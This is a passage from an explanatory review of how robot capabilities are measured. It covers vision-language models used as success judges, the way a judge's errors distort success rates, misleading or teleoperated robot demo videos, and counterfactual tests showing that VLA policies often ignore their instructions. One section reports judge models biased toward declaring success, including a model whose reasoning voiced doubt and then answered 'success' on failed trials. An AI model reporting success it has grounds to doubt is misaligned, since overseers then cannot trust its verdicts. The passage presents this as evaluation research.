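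Checks that rely on human reviewers or physical sensors have the same problem as coded ones. A reviewer can watch a clip that ends before the mug falls, and a scale can record a lift just before the gripper loses its hold. For any check, someone has to decide how long a success must last.

### Vision-language models as judges

Watching every trial takes a lot of time, so researchers increasingly give the job to vision-language models. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. Each model received the instruction and images of an attempt and classified the attempt as a success or failure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model classifies correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 on this measure, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

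The models did fairly well when they only had to see which object had moved, but much worse when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. On assembly tasks, no model scored above 0.60. The overall scores may also overstate the models' ability, because they exclude attempts that several sources had graded as partly successful or suboptimal.

Some models were biased towards reporting success. Across 30 failed kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 Flash detected only 40% of the failures in the main test and 57% in a later run with more deterministic settings. The researchers also read some of Gemma-4-31B's written reasoning, which often included a doubt before the final answer of "success". In one case it described an apple as clearly visible in a bowl, although the robot had dropped the apple on the way. The researchers reviewed only a small share of the errors and followed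 no fixed protocol, so their review cannot show how common the pattern is.

In an error much like the hovering hand, a gripper failed to close on some grapes. They looked held from one camera, but two others showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and still classified the attempt as a success, so extra cameras help only if the model compares their views.

All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below the general-purpose models they were built from, though two of the gaps were tiny. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that earlier test were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored about the same. On a later set of 30 failures and 30 successes, RoboFAC-7B labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

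Specialized training may still help when a model judges the same kind of robot it was trained on. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* reports that a model detected subtle failures better after training on a policy's own successes and failures. Cropping the image to the important area also helped slightly in Navasardyan and colleagues' tests, raising Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong.

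*RoboVista* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the smaller decisions that robots make during a task. On a gasket assembly line, for example, a model must judge whether a gasket is properly seated and then choose whether to reseat or fasten it. The benchmark has 474 multiple-choice questions written by robotics experts, each with five options, so guessing would score 20%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 56.5% correctly overall and 48.4% in the industrial category. These questions also cover matters such as which object to pick up next, so 48.4% is not the model's accuracy at judging gaskets, but it is still a poor score for a model that is supposed to supervise a production line.

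When Xie and colleagues asked 11 models to reason step by step, all of them scored lower on perception, though GPT-5 and the Qwen3 models dropped by less than two points. Neither benchmark included the strongest models of late 2026, so current judges may be considerably better, but a factory would have to test them on its own gaskets to find out.

### How a judge's errors change the success rate

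Suppose a robot really succeeds in a share p of its trials. The judge wrongly accepts a share a of the failures and wrongly rejects a share b of the successes. The measured success rate is then

measured rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

With a = 20% and b = 10%, 100 trials would on average give these results:

| Real successes | Successes the judge accepts | Failures the judge accepts | Measured rate |
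|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 27% |
| 50 | 45 | 10 | 55% |
| 90 | 81 | 2 | 83% |

The judge makes the weak robot look almost three times as good as it is and the strong robot look slightly worse. The real gap of 80 points between them shrinks to 56. More trials would measure the wrong rates more precisely without correcting them.

In general, a judge multiplies the gap between two robots by 1 − a − b, which equals twice its balanced accuracy minus 1. A balanced accuracy of 0.77 leaves 54% of the real gap, and 0.60 leaves only 20%. If a person carefully checks a sample of the verdicts to estimate a and b, an evaluator can recover the real rate:

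p = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the weak robot, this gives (27% − 20%) / 70%, or 10%.

The correction works only if a and b are right for the robot being scored, and they often depend on how it fails. Suppose robot A succeeds half the time and otherwise drops things in plain view, so the judge accepts only 5% of its failures. Robot B succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise stops just short of contact, so the judge accepts 40% of its failures. If the judge rejects 10% of both robots' successes, A scores 47.5% and B scores 60%, even though B is the worse robot. The bell task had this kind of uneven error, since the faulty check raised the scores of π₀.₅ and X-VLA but not LingBot-VA. In the extreme case of the hovering hand, a robot that never grasps anything could score close to 100%.

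### Grading predicted video

A newer method scores generated videos instead of real trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that takes one image of the starting scene and a sequence of robot movements, and generates a video of what would happen. GPT-5 then judges from the video whether the task succeeded. Across six policies, each tested on 90 sessions, the predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the rates on real robots and an average error of 2.41 percentage points, or about two sessions in 90.

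This method adds a third vision system that can be wrong, the video generator. Robot datasets contain mostly successes, so a generator may not have learned what failure looks like. Before Tu and colleagues trained their generator to handle failures, it could show a cup hanging in the air after the gripper let go, and a judge cannot detect a drop that the video doesn't show.

The correlation is good evidence that the method could tell strong policies from weak ones in this group, but it is based on only six policies. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.998, and even that range assumes the six are a random sample. The method's error could be much larger for a new policy that fails in an unfamiliar way.

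The correlation is also weak evidence about single trials. If a policy succeeds in the first 45 of 90 sessions, but the predicted videos show success only in the last 45, both success rates are 50% and every individual prediction is wrong. Real errors are unlikely to be this extreme, but false positives and false negatives can still cancel out in the overall rate. Tu and colleagues do not report how often the predicted and real outcomes matched session by session, which a developer would need to know to predict whether the robot will fail in a particular trial.

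The movements may also reveal the outcome if the researchers recorded them during the real sessions, as the matched design suggests. A robot that misses a cup often reaches for it again, and the generator would receive that second reach as input. The method might then be less accurate for a policy that had never run on a real robot.

In a separate simulated test, Tu and colleagues used predicted videos to make individual decisions. The generator predicted the results of four possible movements, another model scored them, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. Success rose from 27.8% to 30.0%. The gain was small, although this test used a different judge and different tasks, so it does not measure GPT-5's accuracy on single trials.

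## What a robot demonstration can show

A researcher who scores trials usually sees all of them or a random sample, while a viewer of a promotional video sees one attempt that the maker chose. The viewer can treat the video as a measurement, but what they can infer from it depends on the room, the objects, the number of attempts, and who or what was controlling the robot.

### Remote control and scripted motion

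A robot can be teleoperated, pre-programmed or autonomous, according to The NESS's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), which was written after an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki. A pre-programmed robot carries out a fixed sequence of instructions, and an autonomous one chooses its own movements. A clip of a robot pouring a drink could show any of the three, but only the autonomous robot has to find the glass itself.

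Dance videos often show pre-programmed motion. Boston Dynamics explained in 2021 that its humanoid robot Atlas constantly adjusted its balance in earlier dance videos but did not sense or react to its surroundings. In the obstacle course the company filmed that year, Atlas used its sensors to fit a small set of template movements to the platforms and gaps in front of it. The acrobatics look similar in both, but only the obstacle course is evidence about the robot's vision.

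### Optimus at Tesla's 2024 event

On 10 October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids walked among guests at an event in Burbank, California, poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that employees elsewhere oversaw many of the robots' interactions with guests, while the robots walked without outside control. One of them said that Elon Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, too late to get the software ready.

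Musk told the crowd that Optimus was "not a canned video" (Understanding AI, 2026), but did not mention the operators in his webcast remarks. Some guests learned of the operators at the event. According to Fortune (2025), the voice from at least one robot told guests, "I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous."

Tesla engineer Milan Kovac wrote that the Optimus robots at the Robotaxi event were "human assisted to some extent", according to Notebookcheck's *Tesla confirms Optimus bots at Robotaxi event were human-assisted*. Kovac added that about 20 robots had walked, balanced and danced on their own for about four hours, with one fall, when somebody's handbag caught a robot's hand.

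If Kovac's figures are right, there was one fall in about 80 robot-hours in a packed crowd, which is much better evidence about balance than a short clip would be. The drinks show that the robot's hands and motors can pour, but they are no evidence that its software can. Kovac's phrase "to some extent" also doesn't specify which movements the operators controlled.

A year later, Musk described a clip of Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated". If that is true, no operator was controlling the robot, but a neural network can follow fixed choreography without using a camera.

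### The launch of Neo

1X launched Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, on 28 October 2025. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) called it "consumer-ready" and wrote that it would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. They also disclosed that owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide Neo through chores it did not know, but they did not explain that the expert would steer the robot remotely.

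Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal had already tested a Neo. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025), she describes a person controlling the robot with a virtual-reality headset. The robot took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. Fortune (2025) reported that Neo did none of the tasks in this test autonomously. The tested robot was a predecessor of the model due in 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Humanoid home robot tested*, so the robot that customers receive may not be as slow.

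Operators also controlled the robot in large parts of the launch videos, according to It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, and many viewers felt betrayed. When 1X posted its launch video on X, it did not say in the text of the post who was controlling the robot. That post had about 69 million impressions by October 2026, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). People who saw only the post could easily have missed what the company disclosed on its website.

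Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, replied that the company uses recordings from remote operation to train Neo to work alone. A post on Daring Fireball dismissed this and said that the product looked like a scam. In a later interview, reported in Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, Børnich said that some teleoperation is necessary for everything to work perfectly from the first day, and that 1X aims to build a fully autonomous robot. His explanation is plausible, since many policies learn from teleoperated recordings. It gives a reason to expect more autonomy later, but it is not evidence of how much Neo had at launch.

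1X has since made the operator easier to notice. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes light rings on the robot's head that change colour while an expert operator is connected, so a viewer who knows the colours could tell whether one was connected in any clip that shows the rings. The same article says the first owners will get a robot that can do only basic tasks on its own.

### Tesla's 2016 self-driving video

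In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through city streets, onto a highway and into a parking space. The opening text said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Elon Musk dictated this text, according to internal emails seen by Bloomberg (*Musk oversaw video that exaggerated Tesla's self-driving capabilities*, The Star, 2023). He also promoted the video on Twitter with the words "no human input at all".

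Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described the video differently under oath in July 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, a Reuters report published by KSL, covers his testimony. Elluswamy said that the team had chosen the route in advance and used 3D mapping of it, and that drivers had taken control during test runs. A test car hit a fence when the team tried to show it parking with nobody inside. He also said the video did not show what the Autopilot in customers' cars could do at the time.

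The testimony Reuters quotes does not show that a person steered during the published run, so the car may have driven itself. The video was misleading because viewers did not know about the map, the interventions or how this car differed from those on sale. A car with a detailed map of one route has less to work out from its cameras than a car on an unfamiliar road, though the testimony does not show how heavily this car relied on the map.

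Tesla did warn its customers to keep their hands on the wheel. Elluswamy, Musk and Tesla did not respond to Reuters, but Elluswamy had testified that the video was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system". Musk's emails, quoted by Carscoops, support this account. He wrote that it was fine to "hardcode some of it" for a demo and that he would be telling the world what the car "*will* be able to do", but the public text used the present tense.

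### How many takes a good clip requires

Neither an operator nor a script is necessary to make an unreliable robot look good. If a robot succeeds with probability p in each independent take, the chance of at least one success in n takes is

P(at least one good clip) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a robot succeeds one time in five, its makers have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of filming at least one success in 20 takes.

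| Success rate per take | 1 take | 5 takes | 20 takes | 100 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If a company announces a single take in advance, a robot with a 90% success rate is 4.5 times as likely to succeed as one with a 20% rate, so a success is evidence of the higher rate. But if the company films 20 takes and publishes the best, both robots will almost always produce a good clip, so the clip hardly helps to tell them apart.

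In its account of the obstacle course, Boston Dynamics reported that Atlas completed one move, a vault over a beam, in only about half of the runs during filming. Ben Stephens, who led the robot's control team, noted that every movement had a small chance of failure and that these chances add up over a routine of almost 90 seconds. For example, if a routine has 20 independent movements and each works 95% of the time, the whole routine succeeds only 36% of the time.

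Cuts make it even easier to produce a good video, because an editor can join successful parts of different takes. Suppose a task has five stages and the robot completes each half the time. It completes all five in about 3% of uncut takes, so 20 takes give a 47% chance of at least one complete success. If the makers instead film each stage separately, up to 20 times, they are almost certain to get a good recording of every stage. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* therefore treats a large number of camera cuts as suspicious.

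Playback speed also affects how skilled a robot looks. Neo took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle of water in Stern's test, but at four times normal speed the trip would last about 17 seconds on screen. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advises viewers to check the speed because robots are usually very slow.

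### Ten successes in ten trials

Showing every trial solves the selection problem, but a short run of successes still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in all of n independent trials, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

For ten successes in ten trials, the lower bound on the success rate is about 74%. A robot that fails one time in four could therefore succeed in all ten trials without extraordinary luck. If the robot really succeeded in 10 of 11 trials, the lower bound is about 64%, but an audience that isn't told about the failure will calculate 74%.

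The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the conditions of interest. Ten attempts at picking up one mug from one marked spot may provide little more evidence than a single attempt, since whatever makes the first one work is likely to make the others work too. Even if the trials were independent, the 74% would apply only to the conditions in those ten trials.

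### Prepared rooms and familiar objects

Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gave Ars Technica the example of a robot that can pour a glass of wine. Levine asks whether it can pour from any bottle into any glass in any environment, which he considers harder than doing a backflip in one stage demonstration.

Training a robot in the room where it will be filmed can make its task much easier. According to Understanding AI, many past demonstrations were so brittle that a change in the lighting could make them fail. Several roboticists were therefore impressed when, at an Nvidia conference in March 2026, the company Generalist showed two robotic arms taking a phone out of its box and putting it back. Generalist said it had only a few days to prepare and had not trained the robot for the task in the exhibition hall. If so,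 the demonstration is evidence that the policy could cope with a new background, but not that it could handle a different phone or box.

Even outside a laboratory, a robot may be handling only objects it has been trained on. Understanding AI's reporter watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes from the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse. Galbot had to train the robot on every new item, which the company said took only five minutes. A buyer whose stock rarely changes may not mind. But a video of the robot picking dozens of products could wrongly suggest that it can pick any product.

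### What one success proves

A single real success in a demonstration proves that the robot's hardware and software can do the task at least once, which is enough to refute a claim that they cannot. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 tasks, including peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich, that he thought would require advances in robotics. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with simple grippers could do by vision alone. He had expected inserting a key to require a sense of force, which the company's robots lacked.

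The same demonstrations also show that a robot can succeed at a task once and still be far from doing it reliably. The robots succeeded 52% of the time, and on almost all the tasks they took four to ten times as long as a person. The researchers had used 176 successful examples to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. At a 52% success rate, filming five attempts would capture at least one success about 97% of the time.

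Even a claim of one success depends on the recording being real. In June 2026 the software company Qualia posted a video of a humanoid washing dishes in a kitchen. Futurism's *Google DeepMind Partner Admits Its Video of a Humanoid Robot Is Fake* reports that after viewers questioned the video, the founder, Fabian Kerj, admitted that the humanoid was "not a real robot". Public competitions offer better evidence because the makers can't choose which attempts the audience sees. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has, which is solid evidence of its ability to run but little evidence that it could do housework.

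Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do everything else a dancing person can, and that many start-ups exploit this assumption to raise money. Here again people mistake performance for competence, and the robot's human shape makes the mistake more likely. Levine recommends large-scale quantitative evaluation in real environments. Hurst and Levine each run or helped found companies that compete for the same investors, but Levine's warning also applies to videos from his own company, Physical Intelligence.

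In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) argues that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. The ten years are a rule of thumb from Brooks's long career, and recent progress may shorten them. In August 2026, for instance, Generalist announced that its latest model could complete a new task after one human demonstration. Even with faster learning, showing a 99.9% success rate by the formula above would still take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

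### What a viewer needs to know

Before inferring an ability from a video clip, a viewer needs to know who or what controlled each part of the robot and whether its movements depended on camera input. The viewer also needs to know how many takes there were, how many succeeded, the playback speed, where any cuts are, and whether the room and objects appeared in training.

Makers often don't state whether the robot in a video is autonomous. In October 2026, the website Token Runner looked at ten videos from six makers. Three, all from Figure, were labeled as autonomous, one had a partial label, five had no label, and the site could not check the last. The sample is small, the site is little known, and a label is only the maker's word, but Figure's labels show that a company can easily provide one.

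A more informative caption might read: "Autonomous, uncut, normal speed. Seven of ten takes succeeded. Neither the kitchen nor the mugs appeared in training." If the takes were independent, a viewer could calculate a 95% lower confidence bound of about 39% on the robot's success rate in that kitchen with those mugs. If the caption said only "autonomous", the viewer could not rule out a success rate of 5%.

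## What robots do when the object or the instruction changes

In a counterfactual test, an experimenter changes one thing, such as the position of a mug or the instruction, and checks whether the robot's behaviour changes as the intended capability requires. The experimenter needs the robot or a simulation of it, because someone watching a video can't change the scene.

### What each rule predicts

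Suppose a robot has learned from recordings to fetch a mug from the left side of a table that also holds a bowl, and to fetch a bowl from the back of a different table. At least three rules fit those recordings. The robot could look for the named object, do the usual task for the table it sees (the scene shortcut), or go to where the named object was in the recordings (the instruction shortcut).

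| Test at the first table | Robot that looks | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fetch the mug", as in training | Takes the mug | Takes the mug | Takes the mug |
| "Fetch the mug", mug moved to the front | Takes the mug | Takes the mug if it tracks its usual target | Reaches left |
| "Fetch the mug", mug removed | Stops or searches | May reach left | Reaches left |
| No instruction | Has no task to do | Takes the mug | Has no place to recall |
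| "Fetch the bowl", bowl on the right | Takes the bowl | Takes the mug | Reaches to the back |
| "Fetch the bowl", bowl at the back | Takes the bowl | Takes the mug | Takes the bowl |

An evaluator needs to change both the object's position and the instruction, because changing only one can miss a shortcut. A robot with a scene shortcut chooses its task from the scene instead of the instruction, but it may still track the mug when the mug is moved. If a robot has instead learned to go to a fixed position for each instruction, asking for the bowl won't expose this instruction shortcut when the bowl is where it was in training. The evaluator also needs to record both where the arm went and whether it succeeded.

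### The LIBERO benchmark

Researchers have run most of these tests in LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. It was released in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Developers of VLAs mostly use 40 of its tasks, in four suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies where the target object is, the Object suite varies which object to pick up, the Goal suite varies what to do in a single scene, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps. Developers train a policy on demonstrations of these tasks and count its successes on the same tasks.

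Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe how little differs between training and testing. They write a task as an instruction l, a visual setting W, a set of objects O, a starting arrangement R₀ and a success check G. For a LIBERO test task, marked with a prime,

l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O, G′ = G, and R₀′ ≈ R₀

In LIBERO, only the starting arrangement changes, by an amount too small for a person to notice. A policy that repeats a recorded movement with slight corrections could therefore score close to 100%. The scores are still a fair measure of whether a policy has learned the demonstrated movements, but they are weak evidence that it can find an object.

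### Moving, replacing and removing the object

Zhou and colleagues changed the starting arrangement by larger amounts in tests of π₀, π₀.₅ and OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from 2024. Success rates for OpenVLA and π₀ dropped to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, while π₀.₅ still had some successes up to about 0.4 units. In the full benchmark, with 50 trials per task, π₀.₅ succeeded in 38% of the Goal suite trials with moved objects, and OpenVLA and π₀ succeeded in none.

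These arms reached for the object's old location even after small moves, which suggests that their policies recall places. A robot that saw the object but reached clumsily would miss somewhere near the object's new location. A fall in success to zero does not by itself show recall, because a large move can take the object outside the training range, where the arm needs movements it was not trained to make.

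Researchers instructed a robot to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the gripper closed on air. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" barely changed the movement. These individual examples show that such behaviour happens, but not how often. They also don't show how the network stores the old location, which researchers have studied by masking attention and whole pathways inside π₀.₅.

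### Seven kinds of change

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, most of them variants of a few designs, under seven kinds of change. The table gives the average drop in success rate across all ten models and the success rates of two of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA trained with a different method.

| What changed | Average fall | OpenVLA-OFT (97.1% before) | π₀ (94.2% before) |
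|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint of the external camera | 62 points | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 points | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise and blur | 40 points | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 30 points | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 30 points | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 points | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background textures | 23 points | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Fei and colleagues summarise their results by saying that performance fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. This is true of π₀ when the camera or the arm's starting pose changed, but OpenVLA-OFT stayed above 30% under every change. Its wrist camera probably helped with new viewpoints, since only the external camera moved. A version without the wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8%.

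The wrist camera also helps explain why some models performed well when the lighting changed. When the researchers blacked out the external camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero. The models therefore depend on camera input, but much of the information they need is in the wrist camera's close-up view.

The layout figures combine trials that added distracting objects with trials that moved the target. For five models, including π₀, distractors had little effect but moving the target caused a large drop in scores. A robot that goes to a remembered location would also ignore distractors, so resistance to them doesn't show that it is attending to the right object. Combining the trials also explains how π₀ could score 70.4% here and zero in LIBERO-PRO.

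Rewording the instruction caused the second smallest drop in performance. This is not good evidence that the models understand language, because a robot that ignores instructions would also pass when the requested action stays the same. To find out whether a robot uses the instruction, a tester has to remove the instruction or ask for a different action.

### Removing the instruction

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran three VLAs on the ordinary LIBERO tasks with and without the instruction:

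| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π₀.₅ | Given | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| π₀.₅ | Removed | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |
| π₀ | Given | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% | 94.2% |
| π₀ | Removed | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |

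The Goal suite is the exception because all ten of its tasks start from the same scene, whereas in the other suites a policy can usually infer the task from the scene. If k tasks share a scene and no single action completes two of them, a policy without instructions can achieve an average success rate of at most 1/k. For the Goal suite that limit is 10%, almost exactly what OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅ scored.

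π₀'s low scores are hard to interpret because a missing instruction is also an unfamiliar input. π₀ may depend on the instruction more than the others do, or the blank may simply disrupt it. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training a model without any instructions. The model scored 90.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, close to the 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% of the same design trained with instructions. On Goal it scored 9.8%, against 97.4%. The LIBERO benchmark itself therefore allows a policy to nearly solve three of its four suites without instructions.

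The RoboCasa benchmark has the same weakness as LIBERO. On 24 of its simulated kitchen tasks, Lian and colleagues' model without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, and the one with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time.

Fei and colleagues also removed OpenVLA-OFT's instructions, but they reported a significant drop only on the Long suite. This conflicts with both of the other experiments and is hard to reconcile with the Goal suite's design, since the image there doesn't show which of the ten tasks the robot should do.

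Lian and colleagues use information theory to explain why training produces policies that neglect language. For an image v, an instruction ℓ and an action a,

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Given the image v, the action and the instruction ℓ can share at most H(ℓ | v) bits of information, where H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. This limit is zero if each scene has only one instruction, and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if each scene has ten equally likely instructions.

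Lian and colleagues' claim that zero uncertainty prevents a model from learning to use the instruction is too strong, because a network could still learn from either cue. The formula shows only that the data don't favor the instruction over the other cue.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark called LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives the robot a different task that is possible there. Its 50 tasks ask for objects that stood in the background during training, for other target objects, for longer sequences, or for objects that the robot never saw in its LIBERO training. They scored what the robot did with the newly named object and also what it did with the object from the original task:

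| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Touched the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π₀ | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

All three models completed the old task far more often than the new one they had been asked to do. The new task's difficulty can't fully explain its low success rate. The last column shows that the robots put away the old object instead, which they would not have done if they were merely clumsy with the new one.

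Fang and colleagues score contact and completion separately because a robot can choose the right object and then drop it. π₀.₅ touched the named object in 30.8% of trials but completed the task in 13.2%, so more than half of the trials with the right contact failed later. Those failures call for better grasping or more practice, whereas a robot that goes to the wrong object has a problem with language or vision, and a single success rate counts both kinds of failure together.

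Fang and colleagues call the contact score "grounding", but it can overstate grounding because a gripper can touch an object by accident or touch both objects in one trial. In the suite with background objects, π₀ touched the named object in 70.9% of trials and the original one in 37.1%, so it touched both in some trials. Contact also does not rule out an instruction shortcut if the named object is where it was in some training scene.

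In another test, the researchers removed the original object and kept the new instruction. In the suite with background objects, this raised π₀.₅'s contact rate from 39.3% to 68.5% and its success rate from 24.4% to 54.4%. π₀.₅ could evidently do many tasks that it failed while the original object was in view. The contact rate may have risen partly because there was one fewer object to choose from.

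The same thing happened on a real arm. Fang and colleagues trained π₀.₅ with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. It touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials for the left cup and 30% for the right. In a different scene, π₀.₅ had to pick up a cube that was absent from this training. It succeeded in five of ten trials, and in four of the five failures it did the practised task instead. These rates are rough because each instruction had only ten trials.

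### Which part of the instruction the robot misses

A tester can also change one part of the instruction at a time. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO's scenes and ran π₀.₅ 20 times on each:

| Part changed | Example | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Pick up the ramekin instead of the bowl | 223 of 760 (29.3%) |
| Destination | Put it on the stove instead of the plate | 0 of 260 |
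| Description of position | The bowl beside the plate instead of the one beside the ramekin | 11 of 100 |
| Action | Open the drawer instead of moving the bowl | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |

π₀.₅ succeeded 93.8% of the time on the 40 original tasks. Its success with new objects ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task, so it does not ignore language in every task.

Hou and Zhao conclude from a score of zero that π₀.₅ never redirects its movement to a new destination, but they counted only completed tasks. A robot that carried the bowl to the old plate and one that dropped it on the way to the stove would both score zero. π₀.₅ can tell destinations apart when it has practised them, since it scored 98.0% on the Goal suite in Fang and colleagues' tests. It seems to have difficulty combining a familiar object with a destination that was never paired with it in training.

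Extra training helped most when it covered few tasks. After Hou and Zhao trained π₀.₅ on a single new task, its success on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%, though it could have achieved this by memorising the task. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the five from 0% to 28%. When they mixed the five with all 40 original tasks, success on the five was only 4%. Hou and Zhao interpret this as a fundamental limitation of VLAs, but they trained only a small set of added weights on one consumer graphics card, so the results may reflect that limited training as much as any limitation of VLAs.

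### Keeping the instruction and changing the image

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse test, keeping each instruction fixed and changing the image. They first trained a small VLA on short movements with instructions such as "lower the object downward toward the target". They then counted how often the arm moved in the instructed direction, using 100 cases per condition. Random movement would score 50%.

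| Image shown with the instruction | Moved in the instructed direction |
|---|---|
| The matching image | 98% |
| No image | 63% |
| An unrelated image of the same scene | 66% |
| An image from the opposite movement | 35% |

The 35% is the most informative result, because the score would have stayed near 50% if the wrong image had only confused the policy. Instead, the arm followed the image more often than the instruction. A robot normally needs an image to know where to go, but these instructions already stated the direction. Lin and colleagues tested one policy of their own on very simple movements, so the percentages may not apply to larger VLAs.

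### Amplifying the difference the instruction makes

Fang and colleagues also propose a correction that works while the robot runs and leaves the VLA's weights alone. At each step, one program computes an action from the image and the instruction, and a second computes an action from the image alone. The difference between them is an estimate of what the instruction contributed, and the method enlarges it:

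a = a_image + ω (a_both − a_image)

Here a_image is the action without the instruction, a_both is the action with it, and ω sets the strength. If ω is 1, the robot does what it would have done anyway. Suppose the familiar mug is on the left and the instruction names a bowl on the right. The image alone leads to a movement 10 cm to the left, and adding the instruction reduces this to 2 cm to the left. Counting rightward movement as positive, with ω = 1.5 the result is

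−10 + 1.5 × (−2 + 10) = 2

so the gripper moves 2 cm to the right. With ω = 3 it would move 14 cm to the right and might overshoot. Fang and colleagues found that too large a value made the robot's movements less accurate. They used 1.5 for π₀ and π₀.₅ and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. If the instruction makes no difference to the action, there is nothing to enlarge and the formula has no effect.

The action predicted without the instruction can come from the same VLA with its instruction removed, or from a separate model trained only on images. The separate model worked better, raising π₀.₅'s contact rate on LIBERO-CF from 30.8% to 46.3% and its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%, while completion of the original task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. But the correction can't supply a skill the robot lacks. For OpenVLA-OFT, completion of the original task fell from 78.6% to 41.0%, while success at the new one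 rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%.

On the real arm, the correction raised contact by an average of 9.4 percentage points and success by 17.2. A few more demonstrations sometimes helped as much. With or without the correction, π₀.₅ failed all ten trials of putting a cup in a basket when it had no demonstrations of the task, and succeeded in eight of ten when it had two. For the left-hand cup, two demonstrations alone gave four successes, and adding the correction gave eight. The separate model roughly doubled the system's memory use, from 8.5 to 16.5 gigabytes, and increased the time to compute each short sequence of movements from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

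### Agents that measure where the object is

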